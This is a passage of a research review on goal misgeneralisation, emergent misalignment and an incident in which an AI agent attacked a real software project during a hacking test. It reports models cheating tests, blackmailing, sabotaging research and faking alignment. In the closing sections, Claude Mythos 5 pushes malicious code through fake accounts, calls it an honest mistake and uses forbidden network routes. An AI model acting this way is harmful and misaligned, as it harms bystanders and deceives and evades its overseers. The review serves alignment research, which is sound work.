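When fitted to all 298 agents, the model identified an agent's preferred object 87.71% of the time, compared with 77.28% for the model that used only the last stage. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered those figures to 79.03% and 71.69%, so part of the model's success comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object.

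Even the scores that best fit each agent's own choices would leave an error of 0.092. Chance variation over 100 episodes would account for only about 0.01 of that, so a single ranking can't fully describe how these agents choose.

### From mazes to language models

Brown and Young want to understand how multi-stage training shapes what the largest AI systems value. Their evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training. The bias towards shape belongs to image networks and has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Networks trained for much longer might also depend less on which features are easiest to learn.

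A more serious gap is that they trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that having so many similar training histories serves much the same purpose as repeating each one. That is reasonable for average patterns, but it doesn't show how reliably a given training history would produce the same preferences if repeated. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that their agents' preferences varied with the seed. This variation matters to a company that trains one very expensive model, because the company needs to know about that model rather than the average.

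Coherent choices may also be weaker evidence of goals in a language model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, slightly better than for the maze agents. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, translations and other texts, and promised an outcome if the text won a competition. AI judges preferred texts written for high-ranked outcomes over texts written for low-ranked ones 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were told to make an effort, their texts won 76.8% of comparisons, so they were capable of better work.

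The maze agents are less open to this objection because they express a preference by walking to an object.

Testing graded versions of the same outcome reveals inconsistency that ordinary pairwise comparisons miss. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same alternatives. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. The GPT-5.4 models met this standard in between 25% and 74% of cases, depending on the model's size and whether it reasoned before answering, and larger models were not consistently better. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), several rankings together also describe such choices better than one does. The maze experiment had no graded versions of an object, so it could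 not have shown whether an agent would choose an object less often after it improved.

The finding that training history matters is the most likely to carry over, and experiments on language models support it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, then on other mixtures of answers. Some models kept most of their original leaning after training on an even mixture with DPO, a method that teaches a model to favour one of two answers. In contrast, a second round of fine-tuning on example answers removed the leaning. Whether early values persist therefore depends on the training method. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) likewise found that different preference-training algorithms produced different values from the same data.

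Liu and colleagues also found that an early political leaning can persist even when ordinary questions don't reveal it. They took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and trained them on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched their answers on 28% of the questions they had answered the Democratic way, while models that had started out Republican switched on 83%.

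Training that comes after the earliest stages can also have a lasting effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a small language model on different text at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. All the copies then went through the same later stages. They behaved almost identically after instruction training, but when DPO was then used to make them more helpful in general, the rate at which they refused harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in copies trained on ordinary web text and by 24 in copies trained on text about harmful requests and how to handle them.

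This protection depended on the safety text coming last. Among copies trained on both kinds of text, those that got the safety text second lost an average of 21 points, and those that got it first lost 36. In the mazes, a goal from the first stage survived because nothing in the second stage was relevant to it, whereas ordinary web text apparently weakened what the safety text had taught.

To predict such effects in a language model, as latent policy gradients does for the mazes, researchers would need a list of the features that the model's values are built from. The maze experimenters had a complete list before training began because they had drawn every object.

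## Choosing training levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Brown and Young's model predicts which goal an agent will learn from ambiguous training. Developers could also make the training less ambiguous by adding levels in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested an automatic way to find such levels.

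### One level in a thousand

The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training levels at random from a fixed source and adjusts the agent to raise its average return. The alternative is to keep choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. Ideally, this leads to a minimax-regret policy, whose regret in its worst level is as low as possible.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely levels, and fetching the coin earns a reward of 1 in each. The coin is at the right-hand end in 999 levels and somewhere else in one. The table compares an agent that always runs to the right-hand end with an agent that always goes for the coin but fails once in every 500 attempts.

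| Agent | Average loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end, flawlessly | 0.001 | 1 |
| Goes for the coin, fails 1 time in 500 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The runner has the better average, so training on averages could produce the proxy goal even though the runner does badly on one level. The coin-seeker has much lower worst-case regret. If a program finds that one level and fills half of the training with levels like it, the runner's average loss rises from 0.001 to 0.5.

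Generating more levels from the same source would not help. A million levels would include about 1,000 separating ones, but their share, and therefore the runner's average loss, would be the same. An agent can still learn navigation from the other levels, as agents did from the varied layouts in CoinRun, but those levels reward the runner as much as the coin-seeker. Moving the coin around a single layout would distinguish the two goals, but the agent would learn little navigation.

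### What the theorems guarantee

Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β the larger share after deployment. In each separating level, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than C on the intended goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training may stop at any policy whose value is within ε of the best possible for the objective it optimises.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first proved that if α is no greater than ε, training on average return may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal. If α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, such a policy loses at most 0.001 in training, well within the tolerance, but more than 0.72 after deployment. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not model which policies training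 tends to find. However, the theorem allows a few training environments that separate the two goals, which the lemma does not.

Their second theorem, on minimax regret, shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets there.

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act perfectly in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
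2. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Deployment is a mixture of these levels, so the policy's average regret there is also at most ε.

In the example, the policy loses at most 0.01 after deployment. The proof doesn't refer to the proxy, so developers needn't know what it is, and the bound rules out capability failures as well as goal misgeneralisation. However, the same ε is much harder to meet on every level than on average, and the theorem does not show that any practical method can meet this stricter requirement.

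The first step of the proof fails if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide the coin behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. It has to guess, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5. It could then lose up to 0.5 in levels where the coin is visible without raising its worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes a similar problem in training. Once regret can't fall further in the worst levels, the program that selects levels keeps choosing those, and learning stalls even if the agent could still improve elsewhere. The paper proposes a refinement of minimax regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a similar refinement would address the weakness in their guarantee.

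### Mazes with misplaced cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games in which a mouse earns rewards for reaching cheese or opening chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The last column gives roughly the share at which domain randomisation stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
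|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed independently | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On separating levels they scored badly at the intended goal but well at the proxy, so this was goal misgeneralisation.

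A share that works in one game may be too small in another. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too small in two of these games. The threshold also depends on how the agent's input represents the game. In Cheese on a Dish, the input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When the input included each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares.

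The regret-based methods needed fewer separating levels. One, prioritised level replay, samples levels from the same source as domain randomisation, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the highest-regret levels in a store of 4,096 for training. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could make more separating levels from existing ones, but not from ordinary levels.

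In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked with 1% separating levels, and some worked with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, which was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels, down to one in 100,000. The other combinations failed once separating levels became rare enough, because the program seldom had one to keep. Some trained agents still missed the cheese at certain positions in a maze.

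Longer training with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of training levels separated the intended goal from the proxy, domain randomisation gradually stopped failing as training continued past 200 million steps. When separating levels were rarer still, it was less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

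Selecting levels for low scores instead of high regret failed. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels the selecting program stored were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. No agent can score in such a maze, so the agents learned almost nothing. Selecting for high regret avoids these mazes because the best possible return in them is also zero, so their regret is zero.

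### When regret is hard to estimate

The exact calculation computed the best possible return in each level from its map, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Practical methods therefore estimate regret.

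Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an estimate of regret that needs no map. It subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there during training. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest there. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is about zero, although a perfect agent would open three.

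This is probably what went wrong in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, so the estimate was too low in the levels that mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels then became a disadvantage, because it let the biased estimates move training further away from those levels.

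Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026) likewise found that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate did better. Combined with a new level generator, it consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve generalisation as a whole, so we don't yet know how well their method exposes proxies.

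*Dreaming in Code* instead selects levels by learnability, favouring those the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This avoids estimating the best possible return, but it could overlook levels that reveal a firmly established proxy. An agent that always runs past a misplaced coin has a success rate of zero in that level, as it would in an impossible one.

### Levels and rewards that someone has to supply

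A program can select only the levels that its generator can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, and it prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original source contained no separating levels. The designers did not need to suspect that the corner was a proxy, but they had to allow edits to the cheese's position. In another experiment, separating levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner. Regret-based training still helped in some cases when the researchers tested the agents with the cheese anywhere, whereas domain randomisation did badly for every size of region.

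The method also needs the reward to be correct in the levels that separate the goal from the proxy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. In Friedl and colleagues' code-checking example, if the engineer missed subtle bugs, the honest agent would have the higher measured regret, so selecting high-regret levels would train the agent not to be honest.

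*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests an extension, left for future work, for rewards that are only correlated with what designers want. Developers would treat the strength of the correlation as unknown and minimise the worst-case regret over its possible values. The main difficulty is estimating how often a policy visits each state.

Even a correctly measured regret does not show how much harm an agent does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible one cannot separate a disappointing result from a disaster. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 without a robot. If the best robot would raise this to 110 and the actual one raises it to 105, its regret is 5 and it has been useful. If the best robot would raise it only to 101 and the actual one lowers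 it to 96, its regret is again 5, but the workshop would be better off without it. Marklund and colleagues therefore use the value without an agent as the threshold for harm, and measure how far performance falls from there towards the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want.

### Separating cases for language models

Developers of language models cannot calculate regret from a map, but they can choose which situations to train on. The blog post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that they should include the high-stakes decisions they worry about, instead of hoping that good behaviour in small tasks will carry over. For example, they could train the model on a conversation in which a user argues persuasively that it should copy itself out of its developer's control.

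The post suggests broadening training along both relevant and irrelevant dimensions, and illustrates them with a network that learns to recognise forks. The number of tines is a relevant dimension, and a network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may fail to recognise one with two. Lighting is an irrelevant dimension, but varying it also helps the network recognise forks in new conditions. For a language model, the relevant dimensions are the kinds of decision it faces, and the irrelevant ones include the length and setting of the conversation.

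A proxy can depend on a dimension that looks irrelevant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic had used almost entirely chats without software tools to train its Claude 4 models to avoid harm. The models behaved worse in tests where they acted with tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the training chats, behaviour in these tests improved slightly but significantly faster, even though the tools were never useful for the user's request.

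They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like three of the tests, in which it had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such opportunities lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a dataset a tenth of the size, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate to about 1%, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

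So the examples closest to the test were not the most useful, which complicates the lesson from the mazes. In a maze, an agent that goes to the corner misses the reward when the cheese is elsewhere, but an example of declining to blackmail someone also fits the narrower rule "decline in scenes like this one". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenes and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

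A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* objected that this kind of training had made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of being tested. Unusual, high-stakes scenarios can look artificial, so a model might learn to behave well only when it suspects a test. The post's author conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired, but thought more examples in more varied settings might help.

Another commenter asked where the right answers would come from, and argued that if developers had a process that produced good decisions in unfamiliar situations, they could use it directly. The author replied that training on the process's answers is more efficient than running it each time, and builds its conclusions into the model. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it doesn't show that the answers would be good.

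A third objection was that nobody knows how to list the relevant dimensions of text, and the author agreed. The post also warns that training a model to reach approved conclusions about its own goals could fail if the rest of its training supports different conclusions, because a capable model might notice the conflict.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* how badly training can fail when it covers only some cases. They first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite, and the questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on A alone then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on B from 40% to zero. The model could still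 answer B questions, but training had selected Alice, who refuses them.

In another experiment, the labels were years. Training on questions labelled 2025 made the model answer those questions, and further training on 2026 did the same for 2026, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. If developers kept retraining such a model on recent tasks, it would still fail on the next year's tasks.

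Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures into the model on purpose and made the labels obvious, so the results show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. If these failures turn out to be likely, the researchers recommend that developers find ways to give reliable feedback on any kind of task and remove clues about the date from prompts.

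## Language models trained on the same behaviour for different stated purposes

Adding a maze with misplaced cheese changes which behaviour earns the reward. Developers of language models can also train the same behaviour but give a different reason for it. In two sets of experiments, models trained on a bad habit became harmful in unrelated situations, while models trained on the same habit with an innocent reason mostly did not.

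### Insecure code for a user and for a class

Fine-tuning often trains a language model on requests paired with replies, which makes similar replies more likely. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. For example, one user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also let anyone on the computer alter the copy. They had first reported the experiment in February 2025.

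The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and said that AIs should enslave humans. Across eight test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

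They compared the model with three kinds of control.

| Fine-tuning data | Requests | Replies | Similar harmful answers elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary coding requests | Code with security flaws | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary coding requests | Code without flaws | No |
| Educational insecure code | Requests for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same flawed code | No |
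| Jailbreak | Harmful requests | Compliance | No |

The jailbreak control shows that the fine-tuning did more than remove earlier safety training. Jailbroken models comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, but they volunteered harmful answers to people who had not asked for them.

The educational control is the most informative because its replies are identical to the insecure ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on either set write insecure code at similar rates, so the educational models did learn the habit. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the harm spreads because of the intention the replies seem to show. Code that helps a teacher who asked for a flaw would be an attack on a user who didn't know the flaw was there. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad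 misalignment* adds that inferring an intention takes fairly advanced reasoning, which would explain why weaker models hardly show the effect.

### Cheating with permission

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar contrast in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task, through reinforcement learning rather than by copying examples.

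*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. A model first learned some ways to cheat, either from hints in its prompt or from further training on invented articles and blog posts. It then practised on coding tasks from Anthropic's training environments, where those cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program with a success signal before any tests ran.

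Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. In other training runs, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The tests left out this permission, so its presence in the prompt can't explain the drop. Giving such permission during training is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models.

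Ordinary safety training removed less of the misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues used human feedback on chat-like conversations to train models that had learned to cheat. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues described a similar gap in Claude 4 models.

### Why the pairs are informative

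In the corridor, the experimenter had to move the coin to find out which objective the agent had learned. The language model experiments instead change which objectives fit the training. Insecure code fits "harm the user" better than "do what the user wants" when the request is an ordinary one, but it fits "do what the user wants" perfectly when the user asks for insecure code. If two models learn the same replies and then behave differently elsewhere, the replies alone cannot explain the difference.

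The trained behaviour is identical across stated purposes for the insecure code, but only similar for the cheating, because there the models generate their own attempts. Golechha and colleagues found that models learn to cheat earliest when the prompt asks them to and latest when it forbids cheating, so permission to cheat also affects the course of training.

The two experiments show that a stated purpose can affect how goals generalise, even when the feedback is wrong in both conditions. Neither shows goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, which requires correct feedback. The fine-tuning examples were deliberately bad, and the coding tests rewarded cheating.

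### A purpose or only a cue?

A referee proposed a less interesting explanation in the *Peer Review File* for the article by Betley and colleagues. The educational requests might act as strong cues. A model could learn to be harmful only when someone mentions a class, which the eight test questions never do.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by wrapping the same questions in a request for class materials, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers to the wrapped ones were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. For GPT-4o models trained on the educational data, the rate on the wrapped questions was only 0.3%.

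So the referee was partly right about GPT-4.1. Some of the harmful tendency remained and appeared when a cue was present. But 7.1% is far below the roughly 50% that GPT-4.1 reached after training on insecure code with no stated purpose, so the cue doesn't explain most of the difference.

Inoculation prompts can leave much stronger triggers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But with the instruction restored, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time, and many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

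That last result is hard to explain if the model takes the purpose into account, because the opposite instruction should then not have the same effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour produce activity inside the model most like that produced by the training context. Similar internal activity predicted revival better than similar wording did.

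The triggers were weaker when training more closely resembled Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 itself had written the training answers, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if the test repeated the prompt, and none were if the test used a prompt with a similar or opposite meaning. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% were misaligned if the test repeated the prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

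These differences may help explain why the permission worked so well at Anthropic, where models trained on their own attempts and reasoned before answering. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the permission to finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on them, the model remained misaligned, especially when acting as an agent. Stating a purpose seems to have less effect when it is added after the behaviour has been produced.

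### Attempts to repeat the results

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the Anthropic experiment with four openly available models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt contained hints, but they only sometimes became misaligned. The most misaligned of these runs averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% misalignment across the tests. The highest rate among runs that used invented documents was 12.8%, although the comparison model for that run had also drifted slightly towards misalignment without learning to cheat.

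Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation. On two tests, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment. A commenter on their post and the person who replied agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. If a model barely becomes misaligned, an inoculation prompt has little to prevent. Their fine-tuning on insecure code raised misalignment by only about 4 percentage points in a 32-billion-parameter model, so open models of this size may be less prone to the effect.

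A later replication by Jose and Stastny (2026), *Shallow Beliefs*, was more successful. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. When the prompt called cheating acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three smaller models.

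Jose and Stastny also tried giving the reason in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents which explained that cheating helps developers find and fix weak tests. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had already made it somewhat worse on one of the misalignment tests, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

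A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how training on that behaviour will generalise. Jose and Stastny think the documents could not override a link between cheating and malice that the model had learned in pretraining. Documents that created a new link worked as intended. When a model had been trained on documents in which reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat led it to give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions.

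Early inoculation sometimes works, however. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a different method before fine-tuning models on risky advice. In one version, misalignment outside the training area fell from 0.41 to 0.17, about as much as with an inoculation prompt.

### A goal, a character or a style

Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. They avoid saying that the model "learned to harm people", which would describe a goal. They told the referees that in one experiment the models behaved much the same whether the prompt offered points or threatened to take them away. One referee thought the educational control was evidence that fine-tuning, loosely speaking, infers the motives behind a reply and strengthens them.

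Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the results by the kind of character the training examples imply. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue texts by all sorts of people and fictional figures. Later training settles which character the assistant is. They predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Someone who hides flaws in a user's code may be malicious, while someone who writes flawed code for a class is being helpful. This explains both pairs of experiments without supposing that the model has a goal of its own.

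Features inside the networks provide evidence for this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features associated with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially activating single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting features could also restore misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features of the helpful assistant also weaken, and that reactivating some of them realigns the model.

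The sarcasm suggests an even simpler explanation. A model that has picked up the style of satirical advice columns might recommend a hitman without playing a villain, let alone wanting anyone dead. But style does not easily explain the agentic tests. In one that Jose and Stastny used, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. Some models invent a violation to bring about that expansion.

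The character account does not easily explain why the behaviour is so uneven. One of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained framed the colleague in 65% of attempts but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from Betley and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful replies. It gave almost no misaligned answers until they asked it to fill in a code template, which raised the rate to 22.3%. The template may call up a different character, but the account predicts very little if it allows a new character for every cue. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) likewise notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

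It is also unclear why training changes a model's whole character when a narrow habit would be enough. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the trained area, but that this requires an extra term in the training objective. General misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable when the network is disturbed. These measurements show training favouring one generalisation over another, which Friedl and colleagues' theorem assumes does not happen.

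The character and goal explanations can both be true, since a villain has aims. The trading test could help separate a specific aim from general nastiness if the experimenter reversed the incentive, so that another violation would shrink the AI's role. A model pursuing its own expansion should then leave the colleague alone. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the character has goals. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of their work, warns that the account may fit future models less well, because developers are adding more and more training after the pretraining that taught the characters.

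## A language-model agent that acted against a real software project

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model's hacking skills. Unlike the models in the earlier experiments, it was not meant to be misaligned.

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 in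 9 of its 43 runs and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the agent first tried the permitted routes and failed. It then guessed that the target network used software from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When another developer warned that the change was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again while pretending to fix it. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text a run could use. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic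 called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Two explanations and what they predict

The agent pursued its plan with some skill, so this was not a capability failure. It might have misread its surroundings. During the run it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August AISI did not yet know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It might instead have pursued the flag whether or not anyone got hurt.

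A simple model separates the two explanations. Let V be what the agent expects to gain from the attack, H the weight it gives to harming a real person, and p the probability it assigns to the target being real. The agent attacks when V is greater than p × H. With V = 1, an agent that cares about bystanders might have H = 20, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance that the target is real is below 5%. An agent with H = 0.5 attacks even when it is certain the target is real.

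Both agents attack if they put the chance of a real victim below 5%. If a tester then convinces them that the target is a real, unrelated person, that estimate rises towards 100%. The first agent should then stop, and the second should carry on as before.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran this test at AISI and describe it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, edited it, and let the model continue from the edited version for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached a real person.

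In every version, the researchers replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the agent was on the live public internet, that the developers were outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would have consequences for real people. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

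With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only attempted or prepared a harmful action. A true rate of 89% would produce that result about one time in twenty, so the clarifications might have had a slight effect, but not the sharp drop we would expect if an innocent misreading had caused the attack.

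When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, the count fell to 3 of 25 runs. So the agent was using the summary and could hold back, although the facts about the victim had not been enough to make it do so. Shah and colleagues' definition of tuning includes changing the prompt, so by that standard the model was capable of the behaviour its testers wanted.

The second explanation does not fully fit either. One of the 16 clarifications was that the planned change to the project would not lead to the flag. An agent that had weighed a stranger's safety against the flag and chosen the flag would have no reason to continue with that change, because V would be close to zero.

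Part of the reason may be that the summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. The replay therefore tested whether facts could make the agent abandon a plan already under way, not whether a fresh agent, told by its user at the start that the developers were real and off limits, would have made such a plan. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that instructions about scope would often come from the user or the developer rather than from a summary. XenoSpectrum likewise reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

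Mythos 5 did not always obey explicit limits in the original test. Some challenges mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. In 7 of the 10 runs with these flawed instructions, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway. An agent could reasonably suspect an error when its instructions make the task impossible, but Mythos 5 could also have stopped and reported the problem.

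Mythos 5 attacked most consistently in the replay. Across ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that doing so would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

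### Reasons that all pointed one way

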